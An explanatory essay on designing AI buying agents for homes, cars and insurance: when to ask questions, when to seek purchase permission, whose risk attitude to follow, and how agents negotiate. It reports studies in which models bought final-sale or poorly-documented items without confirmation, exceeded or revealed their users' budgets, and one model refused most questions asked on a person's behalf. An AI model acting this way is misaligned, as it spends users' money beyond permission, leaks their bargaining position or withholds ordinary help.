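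OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response in 93 percent of 4,320 tasks. It made 321 errors, 303 of them in tasks where it should have just acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in such tasks. The researchers also ran half of the tasks with prompts that specified the form of the answer and had the model list its evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 93 to 98 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 86 to 94 percent. A buying agent could make the same list before it asks the user a question.

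The rule doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A user who chose P over R might still be slightly better off with Q, so an agent that follows the rule would ask again. Under minimax regret, the agent could decide that a possible loss of 3.7 points is small enough to ignore. If each point is worth $1,000 to the user, the second question gains them about $500 on average, which is easily worth ten seconds of their time. If the three options were pairs of shoes and each point were worth ten cents, the agent should just pick one.

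### What a question costs

Asking too many questions burdens the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed their wishes only when the agent asked. Limits of one to three questions per task cut a measure of the user's effort by 36 to 73 percent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score. The score makes the limits look better than they were, because the agents could earn much of it without asking anything. Of the improvement that came from asking, they kept only 49 percent with a limit of one question and 80 percent with a limit of three.

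Pointless questions, such as asking a customer to confirm their only order, seem to tire people more than long ones. Human annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. A rating of the questions' usefulness predicted which conversation they found more tiring 74 percent of the time, while word count predicted it only 57 percent of the time. When the agents checked each question against the user's earlier answers before asking it, the measured effort fell by another 13 percent, with almost no drop in the task score.

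In the shopping tasks, however, the agents asked too little. Each simulated shopper had about seven unstated requirements, and agents with no limit on questions learned only 31 percent of them. Li, Lin and colleagues found that models asked unnecessary questions. The results probably differ because that study's tasks showed the model exactly what was missing, whereas a shopping agent has to notice for itself that nobody has mentioned a price limit.

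For a home, missing a requirement is clearly a worse mistake than asking an unnecessary question. A viewing takes half a day, so a question that prevents one unsuitable viewing saves enough time to ask dozens of others. The agent should also repeat the important questions after the first viewings, since a buyer who preferred R for its space may change their mind after trying the commute.

### Permission to buy

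Even an agent that knows exactly what the user likes doesn't know what it may do without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested this with 270 imaginary purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. They based each shopper's main concern on real reviews, such as repeated complaints about shoes that don't fit. In the most favorable case, the product suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the main concern, the price was normal, and the shopper could return the item. The researchers then made the case worse, usually by changing one fact. They made the sale final, removed the information about fit, or added an unexplained discount from a seller with no ratings.

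Fifteen annotators played the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do alone: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". Even in the most favorable case, they ruled out automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and 33 of those 37 were "confirm first". They agreed most about final sales, where nearly everyone wanted a confirmation, and disagreed a great deal about low prices and poor matches to the shopper's taste.

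The researchers tested sixteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba on the same cases, with five standing instructions that ranged from cautious to permissive. The most cautious told the model to ask if it had any doubt, and the most permissive began "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself". The table shows how often, on average, the models held back from buying.

| Problem with the purchase | Most cautious instruction | Most permissive instruction |
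|---|---|---|
| Final-sale clothing | 92% | 17% |
| Nonrefundable hotel room | 81% | 10% |
| Missing or conflicting information, clothing | 100% | 60% |
| Missing or conflicting information, hotel | 98% | 59% |

Models differed widely in how often they bought when the information was weak. Even under the most permissive instruction, Google's Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 almost never bought, while small models such as GPT-5 mini almost always did. In 60 percent of the purchases made on weak information, the model had reported that the information was missing or conflicting. But almost every model, including those that were careful about weak information, became much more willing to buy final-sale items as the instructions became more permissive.

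A user who tells an agent not to bother checking has arguably given it permission to buy, and the annotators weren't responding to that instruction. But that user probably has ordinary, returnable purchases in mind. The models also followed limits that the user had stated. They bought items priced 20 percent above the shopper's stated maximum in only 0.4 percent of cases, and even the models that bought everything below the limit stopped above it. A user who wants a say in every nonrefundable purchase should therefore state that as a rule, and the payment software should enforce it.

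Shimizu and colleagues also had a second, cheaper model judge whether the product information settled the shopper's concern, and required a confirmation when it didn't. This check stopped every purchase based on weak information, with about a quarter as many confirmations as a policy of always asking. Relying on the buying model's own judgment of the evidence caught only 60 percent of these purchases. The researchers wrote the gaps in the information themselves, so the test was easier in this respect than shopping from real product pages, which are messier.

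### Learning where one person draws the line

The annotators' disagreement was partly predictable. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers could predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a new case, with a median score of 79 percent. In a separate comparison across both kinds of purchase, models trained on each person's own answers were right 82 percent of the time. The best single combination of language model and instruction reached 72 percent, as did choosing the best of 80 combinations separately for each person. Always guessing the person's more common answer would have scored 68 percent, so the gain from personal data is moderate.

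The choice of model and instruction mostly sets how willing the agent is to buy in general. It can't capture a person who will accept any returnable item but always wants to hear about a discount from an unknown seller. When the researchers added each annotator's rules to the prompt, all sixteen models made fewer purchases that the annotator hadn't allowed. The range across models fell from 39 to 87 percent of such cases to between 11 and 48 percent. The models also missed more of the purchases that the annotator would have allowed, 36 percent instead of 15. The researchers tested the rules on the same cases they had drawn them from, so results on new cases would probably be worse.

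The study has other limits. The researchers knew the annotators, and two of them co-wrote the paper, though excluding those two changed the results little. All the annotators imagined being somebody else, and none spent or lost money. Their agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody answered the same cases twice, so some apparent differences between annotators may be people changing their minds. The study didn't test GPT-6 or any Anthropic models, and newer models may hold back more.

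The most relevant result for buying a home comes from the one annotator who judged all 270 cases. A model trained on that person's answers about clothes or hotels predicted their other answers in the same category 83 to 91 percent of the time. It predicted their answers in the other category only about 31 percent of the time, roughly the same as guessing at random among three answers. This evidence comes from only one person, but if permission to buy a jacket is such a poor guide to permission to book a room, it is an even worse guide to permission to buy a house.

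### Confirming a home purchase

Asking the user to confirm every routine purchase defeats the purpose of having an agent. Suppose a confirmation takes five minutes and the user values that time at $5. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that the user would refuse, multiplied by what a mistake would cost them, is more than $5. The table applies this test to a $40 sweater and to the lowest estimates for the $450,000 home.

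| Step | Cost of a mistake | Worth confirming if the chance of refusal is above |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a returnable sweater, with $8 return shipping | $8 | 63% |
| Buying a final-sale sweater | $40 | 12.5% |
| Putting a home deposit at risk | $4,500 | 0.11% |
| Closing on the home | $31,500 | 0.016% |

No agent can be sure enough of a user's wishes to close on a home without asking. This holds even if the user is a careless reader who catches only one mistake in ten, because that raises the last threshold to only 0.16 percent.

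The user already has to sign for the home, so an agent is more likely to skip confirmations earlier in the purchase. It might pay a deposit, waive an inspection to make an offer more attractive, or tell the seller's agent the highest price the user would pay, a disclosure it can't take back. The AI agent should ask the user before each of these steps, however well the home fits. It doesn't need to ask before reading listings, questioning sellers or booking a viewing that the user can cancel. The user is more likely to read the important requests if the agent leaves these out.

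The agent can't realistically learn a user's limits from experience, since nobody buys 30 or 40 homes. It could ask about 40 imaginary steps instead, but a real purchase involves perhaps ten binding ones, so asking about those as they come up is quicker. This may also work better than having users write rules in advance. Shimizu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ting Yan in which such rules did worse than having users approve each action.

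When an agent asks for approval, it should tell the user what will become binding, what it would cost to back out the next day, and what it hasn't been able to check. The agent still needs to check those things after the user approves. For example, a user who approves an offer on a house by a river knows no more about its foundations than the agent does, so the agent still needs an inspection.

The agent has to ask whether to withdraw while the user still has time to read the inspection report and think about it before the right to withdraw lapses. The user and the agent should also agree beforehand on what the agent will do if the user doesn't answer. One buyer may want the agent to request an extension and withdraw if the seller refuses, while another would rather risk the deposit than lose the house.

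## Whose attitude to risk should the agent follow?

A user can tell an agent which homes they like and which steps need their approval without saying how much risk they want to take. The agent could then copy the user's attitude to risk or apply one that its developer considers sensible. These approaches can lead to different purchases, because a developer sets a policy for many users while each user lives with a single result.

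### One household and a million

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this question the moral proxy problem. It may be unclear whether an artificial agent is a proxy for the individual user or for those who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators. In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue center can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But for a designer who sets the rule for 100 such emergencies, the cautious rule is hard to defend, because the riskier rule would save an average of 150 people instead of 100, with a less than 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

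The same conflict can arise with insurance. Suppose flood cover costs $600 a year, and each home has a 0.5 percent chance of a flood that does $80,000 of damage. The average loss is $400, so going without cover saves $200 a year on average. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier to choose among three homes, a household with $100,000 should still buy the cover, because the flood risk is as bad for it as a certain loss of about $800. For a household with $2 million, the risk is only as bad as a certain loss of $408, so by this measure it should not buy the cover. But if its members want the cover anyway because they hate the thought of losing $80,000 at once, an agent that acts only for them has a good reason to buy it.

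Now suppose a developer makes this decision for a million households. If the households go without cover, they save $600 million in premiums each year, and about 5,000 of them have floods, which cost $400 million in total. If the floods are independent, the number of flooded homes will almost certainly be within 300 of 5,000. The developer can therefore be nearly sure that the households as a group will gain close to $200 million every year, although no single household can count on a gain.

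But the households don't share this gain. About 995,000 of them are $600 better off than if they had bought cover, and 5,000 are $79,400 worse off. The developer could spread the losses by insuring the households itself, which would mean collecting about $400 from each and paying for the damage.

Adding up dollars also leaves out how much the losses hurt. If all the households have $100,000 and the developer adds up their utility instead, going without cover makes the total worse, however many households there are. Thoma's argument applies to what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, a preference for the safer option even after counting outcomes at their full value to the person. It doesn't apply to the caution of the households with $100,000, which comes from each extra dollar mattering less than the last. The argument therefore gives the developer some reason to overrule the household with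 $2 million, but none to overrule the one with $100,000.

Thoma's calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, and floods often aren't. In a year when a hurricane flooded 50,000 of these homes, going without cover would save $600 million and cost $4 billion.

Thoma doesn't choose between the two positions, because both have drawbacks. If agents follow the caution of individual users, the total result will almost certainly be worse than it could have been. If they follow a policy designed for the whole group, companies or governments take over decisions that people used to make for themselves and that reasonable people disagree about. The case for following the user's attitude to risk seems stronger when the agent spends the user's money and the user bears the loss. The case for a common policy is stronger for a self-driving car, whose choices endanger other people.

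### Copying the user or offering a few profiles

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) describes two ways to design an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk and tries to act as the user would. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk and users choose among a few versions, an approach modeled on the menu of funds in a retirement plan. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 percent. An aggressive one would have returned 10 percent a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4 percent. Even the aggressive portfolio isn't all stocks, so the menu also limits how much risk a customer can take.

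The choice between these designs depends partly on whether people care about risk itself or only about results. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has still lost something if they care about the risks that others take with their savings as well as the money. A homeowner might feel a similar loss on learning that an agent had left them without flood cover for a year in which there was no flood.

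Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward ready-made profiles, partly because an agent can't copy an attitude that nobody can measure well. In a standard test by Holt and Laury (2002), people choose between a safer and a riskier lottery in ten rows, and the chance of the larger prize rises with each row. The later a person switches to the riskier lottery, the more risk averse they are. Between 56 and 81 percent of participants were risk averse, depending on the version. People were more cautious when they played for real money than for imagined money, and they tended to underestimate this difference. Different tests also rank the same people differently by how cautious they are.

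Asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 is much simpler and appears to be more reliable. In a survey by Dohmen and colleagues (2005), the correlations between people's ratings for areas such as driving, health and money were about 0.5. That suggests a general attitude, but also a lot of variation between areas, so an agent shouldn't assume that a user who arrives at the airport at the last minute wants less home insurance. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using the general rating to place each user in one of five classes, then adjusting the agent's behavior separately for each kind of decision.

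Newer evidence is a little more favorable to copying. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI, and then make 13 similar choices, with real payments. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of the later choices from the earlier ones, 71 percent from the written instructions, and 65 percent with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions, provided they weren't easy ones. Among participants for whom one method was more accurate, 56 percent picked that method, which is not significantly better than chance.

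An improvement of 9 percentage points is modest, especially since the later lotteries resembled the earlier ones and the amounts were small. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent may learn more by asking a user to choose between two policies than by asking the user to describe their attitude to risk.

### What the developer owes the user

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for the risks their agents take, whichever design they use. A developer is negligent if it never tests how its agent handles risk, and reckless if it knows the agent takes unreasonable risks and releases it anyway. They recommend that developers publish each agent's track record, explain who is responsible for what, and exclude extreme attitudes to risk, such as an investment agent's willingness to put all of a client's money into lottery tickets.

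A developer also has to choose a default for users whose attitude to risk it doesn't know. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we decide for another person, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless we know that person's actual attitude. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to drive without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people by depriving them of possible gains. Treating a missed gain as less serious than a loss already assumes risk aversion.

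Buchak's default seems right for losses the user couldn't recover from, such as an uninsured fire. For smaller risks, it can waste a lot of money, as many people's own insurance choices already do.

### When the user's caution is a mistake

In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) found that most customers of a home insurer paid much more for low deductibles than the extra cover was worth on average. A typical customer with a $500 deductible paid about $100 a year more than with a $1,000 one. Fewer than 5 percent of customers made a claim in a given year, so the extra $500 of cover was worth less than $25 a year on average. Ordinary risk aversion can explain such choices only if it is implausibly strong.

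Thoma's point about repetition applies here to a single user, who buys home insurance every year. Suppose the chance of a claim is 5 percent a year. Over 30 years, the $1,000 deductible saves $3,000 in premiums and costs an extra $500 for each claim. The user comes out behind only after seven or more claims, a probability of about 1 in 1,700. The average gain is $2,250. The same person gets the savings and bears the extra costs, unlike in the case of the million households, where they can fall on different people.

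Some choices are mistakes under any attitude to risk. If it costs $600 a year to lower a deductible by $500, the buyer loses at least $100 whether or not they have a claim. Economists call such an option dominated. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied nearly 24,000 employees of a large US company where almost every health plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a high one. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and the extra spending came to 24 percent of their premiums. Employees with low incomes were more likely to make this mistake.

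Many other firms price their plans the way that company did. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) estimates that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of firms, and that choosing it typically saves more than $500 a year.

An agent that copied these employees' choices would buy them the dominated plan. That would be a success by Ellis and Huang's measure, which is based only on how well the AI predicts what the person chooses. Further experiments by Bhargava and colleagues suggested that people had compared the plans naively, and that few had an informed wish to avoid high deductibles. So an agent that does the arithmetic for them helps them get what they want.

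Correcting users sometimes means buying more insurance. *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* (2025) examines the opposite mistake, in which homeowners have too little cover to rebuild after a total loss. An agent could often correct both mistakes by raising the deductible and spending the savings on a higher coverage limit.

One argument against correcting a user's choice is that the agent may not know the reasons for it. A household with $300 in the bank may be unable to find $1,000 after a pipe bursts, so a low deductible can make sense even if it is overpriced. Some people who could manage $50 more a month but not a sudden bill of $500 might knowingly prefer even the dominated plan. Others are willing to pay to worry less. The company behind the agent may also have its own reasons to "correct" users, for instance if it earns a larger commission on certain policies.

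The agent can usually tell a mistake from a preference by showing the user what each plan would cost in a year with no claims and in a bad year. A user who made an arithmetic mistake will probably change their mind. If the user still wants the low deductible, the agent should buy it, because $75 a year is too little to justify overruling an adult who understands the choice. If the user wants to leave a $400,000 house uninsured, the agent should press harder and ask them to confirm that they could bear the loss.

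People already accept help from advisers whose values differ somewhat from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that this can be rational if the adviser's greater competence outweighs the difference, but shows that handing over every decision requires almost perfect agreement in values. A user may therefore be wise to let an agent compare health plans even if it is slightly more willing to take risks than they are, but not to let it decide how much of their savings to put into a house.

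### How human advisers choose for clients

Research on people who choose for others doesn't give developers a clear model to follow. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, cite a 2019 review by Batteux and colleagues for the view that people are often, though not always, more cautious for others than for themselves. But a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), *Decision making for others involving risk*, found that people take slightly more risk for others on average. An agent that imitated human delegates could therefore take either more or less risk than its user would.

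US financial regulation sets more definite standards. Under the older suitability rule, a broker needed a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suited the customer's finances, goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. This is close to satisficing, because several products could pass the test and the broker could recommend any of them, including the one that paid the highest commission.

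Since June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, and not to put their own interests first. Brokers must consider costs and the reasonable alternatives they could offer, but they don't have to find the single best product on the market. Investment advisers have a broader fiduciary duty of care and loyalty, which generally lasts as long as the relationship with the client.

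Suppose two funds both suit a cautious client and differ only in that one costs $400 a year more and pays the broker a bonus. Both could pass a suitability test, but recommending the expensive one would be very hard to defend under the best-interest rule. A shopping agent that earns commissions creates the same conflict of interest, but these rules cover investments, not homes, cars or ordinary home insurance. Most states have a best-interest rule for annuities. For home insurance, many states require a human agent to do little more than obtain the cover the customer asked for, unless the agent has taken on a larger advisory role.

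Neither standard depends only on the client's tolerance for risk. A client may be willing to gamble money that they need for next year's rent, and a good adviser considers both facts. As Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, an adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help. A buying agent could likewise refuse to arrange a ruinous purchase while leaving the user free to make it themselves.

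### The attitudes that models already have

If neither the user nor the developer sets an attitude to risk, the agent will probably follow whatever attitude its language model acquired in training. In 2025, Song, Liu and colleagues found in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* that two older models were more risk averse than human participants. Many newer models are close to risk neutral, meaning that they choose by average value. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a certain number of tokens and a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens. In this test, a risk-neutral model switches to the certain option at about 9.5 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so whether it was choosing for itself or for a person. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a person, and Kimi K3 at 9.6 and 7.8. When choosing for a user, those two models would give up roughly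 a fifth of the gamble's average value to get certainty.

The leading models were more cautious with larger amounts. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value Opus 5 would give up for certainty grew from about 5 to 15 percent. The share grew from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests on grocery purchases may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will buy a house. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found more consistency across subjects, with some models keeping a similar attitude in navigation, medical triage and finance.

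The risk-neutral models were also the most consistent. Rewording the question or changing how the options appeared hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, while Opus 5's switching point moved by as much as 1.5 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the consistent models simply calculate each option's average and choose the higher one. When an older GPT model chose the option with the higher average, 35 percent of its answers never engaged with the scenario, compared with 93 percent for a newer GPT model.

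This is a problem if the scenario contains the facts that matter. An agent that compares only average dollars would decline flood cover for the household with $100,000 to save $200 a year. The models sometimes responded to such facts. When the choice concerned a pension fund for teachers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 all became strongly risk averse. In one answer, Opus 5 cited retirees' limited ability to recover from a shortfall. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer 69 percent of the token questions on a person's behalf, so the main analysis excludes it.

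The way a company runs an agent can change its attitude to risk too. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that has to stop when its resources run out can become more or less cautious than the person it acts for. For example, a buying agent with a limited search budget might settle early for a safe choice because it could run out before finding a better one, even though the user would have paid for more searching.

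All of Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles had even odds and imaginary payoffs, whereas insurance mostly concerns rare, large losses. A developer could test its agent on such a loss by giving it the flood policy and changing only the user's savings. If neither household has expressed a preference and the agent gives the same advice to the one with $100,000 and the one with $2 million, it isn't taking into account how a flood would affect each of them.

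## What objective should the agent have for a home, a car and an insurance policy?

A developer who knows how an agent handles risk still has to specify its objective. The simplest objective is to buy the option with the highest expected fit within the user's budget. Another is to buy the first option that meets the user's requirements. A third combines several of the rules discussed so far. The agent excludes options that could cause losses the user can't bear, searches up to a stated standard, ranks the remaining options by expected utility, and asks the user before it commits.

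### The combined objective

As a formula, the agent chooses

the x in S with the highest U(x), subject to L(x) ≤ B

S is the set of options the agent has found by the time it stops searching. U(x) is the expected utility of option x, based on estimates that the agent has pulled toward the average to allow for its errors. L(x) is the largest plausible loss from x, and B is the largest loss the user could bear. In the examples below, a loss counts as plausible if it has at least a 1 percent chance of occurring while the user has the home, car or policy.

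The agent would follow these steps:

1. Ask the user for their requirements and for B, and calculate the reservation value R from what further search costs.
2. Search, and drop any option whose L(x) is above B, unless an inspection, a contract term or insurance could bring the loss down cheaply.
3. Stop when the best remaining option has a U(x) of at least R and no other option is worth inspecting first.
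4. Rank the remaining options by U(x).
5. Ask the user before each step that binds them.

The agent applies the loss limit before it ranks the options, so a beautiful garden can't make up for a serious risk of bankruptcy. The limit is useful because the utility of a rare disaster is probably the least reliable number the agent has, and a dollar limit is easier for the user to set. In theory, an accurate utility for bankruptcy would be low enough to make the limit unnecessary. The limit also treats a 0.9 percent chance of an unbearable loss very differently from a 1.1 percent chance, so the agent should show the user any excellent option that only just fails.

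| Number | Who sets it | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bearable loss (B) | User, from savings and income | Almost nothing passes, and the user keeps renting | One bad purchase can ruin the user |
| Chance at which a loss counts | Developer, with the user free to change it | A housing crash plus a lost job excludes every home | Rare disasters pass unnoticed |
| Cost of further search, which determines R | User for their time, agent for fees and rent | The search drags on and good homes sell | The agent stops too early |
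| Reliability of the scores | Developer, by comparing old scores with later appraisals | Good options look average | Overrated options win |
| Aversion to risk in U(x) | User, with a cautious default from the developer | The user takes risks they dislike | The user overpays for safety |
| Cost of a mistake above which the agent asks | User | The user approves requests without reading them | The agent commits the user without permission |

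Nobody appears to have tested this proposed objective as a whole. A developer could give the same old listings to three agents that differ only in their objective, then compare their choices with what later inspections and resales revealed. That would test how the choices turned out financially, but not whether users like them.

### A home

Suppose a user will have $100,000 left after the down payment and wants to keep $20,000 for emergencies, so B is $80,000. The agent finds three homes that meet the requirements. The table shows each home's value to the user minus its price, in thousands of dollars.

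| Home | Estimated fit | Expected value after allowing for error and risk | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townhouse, found first | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Bungalow | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Hillside house | 90 | 17 | 130 |

The hillside house has superb photographs, but the listing contains few facts. There is a 10 percent chance that its retaining wall is failing, which would leave the user 130 worse off. The house has a 30 percent chance of being worth 70 and a 60 percent chance of being worth 15, so its expected value is

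0.3 × 70 + 0.6 × 15 − 0.1 × 130 = 17

An agent that chooses by expected fit buys the hillside house, while one that takes the first acceptable home buys the townhouse, which is worth slightly more on average and can't ruin the user.

Under the combined objective, the agent needs a rule for when to stop searching. Suppose a new home that passes the loss limit appears once a month, its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and waiting for it costs the user 3.7 in rent and viewings. The reservation value, which is the lowest value the agent should accept, is then about 39, so the agent should pass over the townhouse and accept the bungalow.

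The agent shouldn't buy the bungalow yet, however. A survey costing 2 would show what the hillside house is really worth, and the user could still fall back on the bungalow:

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 − 2 = 47

Somebody else might buy the bungalow during the survey, but the user would then return to a search worth 39, so ordering the survey is still worth at least 46. The risk matters much more to a user who must move this month and would have to settle for the townhouse after losing the bungalow. For that user, the survey is worth ordering only if the chance of losing the bungalow is below 50 percent.

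### A car

Once the user has chosen a car model, they have made most of the decision about fit. Suppose 60 three-year-old hatchbacks of that model are for sale nearby, at prices spread evenly from about $21,000 to $25,000. An agent that ranks them by fit might pay $24,600 for one in the user's favorite blue, even if the color is worth only $400 to the user. An agent that takes the first one under $25,000 pays about $23,000 on average.

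The combined objective means comparing total costs. Suppose the cheapest ordinary copy costs $21,100, and 8 percent of such cars have a hidden fault that costs $6,000 to repair. Buying without a check costs $21,580 on average. A mechanic charges $200 and finds three-quarters of the faults. If the agent moves on to a similar car whenever the mechanic finds a fault, the average cost is about $21,440.

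Now suppose a car of the same model is listed at $19,300. A price that low suggests a fault, so suppose the chance of one is 40 percent. If the agent buys the car without an inspection, it costs $21,700 on average, more than an ordinary one. If the agent sends the mechanic first and returns to the ordinary cars when the mechanic finds a fault, the average falls to about $20,740, which is $700 less than buying an ordinary car.

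The loss limit rules out nothing here for a user with $10,000 in savings. If the user could bear a loss of only $4,000, it rules out even a car that passes the inspection, because that car still has a 2 percent chance of a $6,000 fault. The agent should then look for a car with a warranty. The warranty will probably cost far more than the average repair bill, but this user couldn't pay for a $6,000 repair and may need the car to get to work.

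### An insurance policy

With insurance, the loss limit is the most important part of the objective. Suppose a house would cost $380,000 to rebuild and the user could bear a loss of $40,000. The user asks for home insurance under $1,700 a year with a deductible of no more than $1,000. Each year there is a 6 percent chance of an ordinary claim and a 1 in 2,000 chance that the house burns down.

| Policy | Rebuilding cover | Deductible | Premium | Average yearly cost | User's loss in a total fire |
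|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $300,000 | $1,000 | $1,560 | $1,660 | $80,000 |
| Full | $400,000 | $1,000 | $1,650 | $1,710 | $1,000 |
| Full, high deductible | $400,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 | $1,650 | $2,500 |

The basic policy is the cheapest one that meets the user's requirements, so it probably has the highest fit. An agent that takes the first acceptable policy may also choose it. Its average cost is within $10 of the high-deductible policy's, a negligible difference, but the basic policy would leave the user $80,000 short after a fire.

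Under the combined objective, the agent rejects the basic policy because a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 adds up to 1.5 percent over 30 years, which fails the 1 percent test. A developer who applied the test to each year separately would miss this danger. The agent still has to check policy exclusions.

The two remaining policies differ only in the deductible, and the user can afford either one, so the agent can compare their average costs. The higher deductible saves $60 a year on average, but the lower one would be cheaper if the chance of a claim were above 10 percent a year. The higher deductible also breaks the user's rule about deductibles, so the agent should show the user the figures and ask which policy to buy.

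### When a simpler objective is enough

Ranking by expected fit requires setting the fewest numbers, so a developer or user has fewer chances to set one badly. It works well when the options carry similar risks and the user can return a bad choice. It may also suit a wealthy buyer choosing among new apartments from one builder, since the apartments have similar defects and warranties and differ mainly in the view.

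The case for taking the first acceptable option is stronger than the home example suggests. The user can see why the agent chose it, and the agent doesn't need to estimate how good other options are likely to be. If every suitable home in town were worth between 18 and 22, the townhouse would be an excellent choice and searching for months more would be a waste. The rule also works well for insurance once the requirements include full rebuilding cover. The agent might then buy the policy with the lower deductible, which costs the user only $60 a year more than the best choice.

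Forgetting a requirement does more damage under this rule, because nothing else in the objective can catch the omission. The combined objective makes the agent look for large losses the user didn't mention, but it has more settings, and some are guesses. If the developer can't estimate how reliable the scores are, a good list of requirements with a loss limit at the top may be the better design.

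### What the seller can learn from the agent's limit

So far the prices have been fixed, but sellers of homes and cars negotiate. Suppose the survey finds that the hillside wall is failing, and the agent turns to the bungalow, which has an asking price of $480,000. The bungalow is worth $520,000 to the user, but going back to the search is worth $39,000, so the agent should walk away at any price above $481,000.

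The user who must move this month has only the townhouse to fall back on, which is worth $20,000, and should be willing to pay up to $500,000 for the bungalow. A seller who learns that this user's lease is ending knows they can ask for $19,000 more, so the agent should keep the lease date as private as the price limit. The agent can be more open with a car dealer, because telling them that another copy of the car costs $21,100 puts pressure on them.

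*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, scores the buyer's agent on the user's limit minus the price if there is a deal, and gives it zero if there isn't. The agent must never reveal the limit. Scoring no deal as zero is correct only if the limit already accounts for the user's alternatives. An agent with a limit of $520,000 would count a price of $510,000 as a gain of $10,000, even if the user would do $29,000 better by continuing the search.

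### What happened when agents bargained

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and had a budget that ranged from 20 percent below wholesale to 20 percent above retail. Its instructions were to get the lowest possible price, reject any deal over budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary.

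Agents still exceeded their budgets, at rates ranging from 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The rate for o3, the strongest negotiator, was 2.73 percent. No agent exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so only the users with the least money were at risk.

Generous budgets caused a different problem, as some agents paid more than the retail price. Often they had told the seller's agent their budget when asked, and the seller then based its offers on that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake. But Zhu and colleagues also found that agents in general settled sooner when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap may arise because a buyer with a small budget can only complete a deal at a low price.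 The rest resembles satisficing, with the budget as the aspiration level.

Buyers using one of three weaker models also paid a DeepSeek-R1 seller 1 to 2 percent more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. On the $480,000 bungalow, 2 percent is $9,600.

These models are all old, but newer ones have problems too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees without asking them to approve any deal. The larger model, Opus 4.5, bought the same item for $2.45 less than the smaller Haiku 4.5 and sold it for $2.68 more, when the median price was $12. Users rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them, so a home buyer with a weak agent might never notice the worse price. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one they already owned.

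### Does revealing the limit always hurt?

In one experiment, agents did worse when they knew the other side's limit, although theory predicts they should do better. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes how five models bargained over groceries worth a few dollars. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer got most of the gain from the trade. With Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles, the buyer's share was 69 percent, compared with 56 percent when both sides knew everything. Informed agents opened with less extreme offers and conceded more than uninformed ones.

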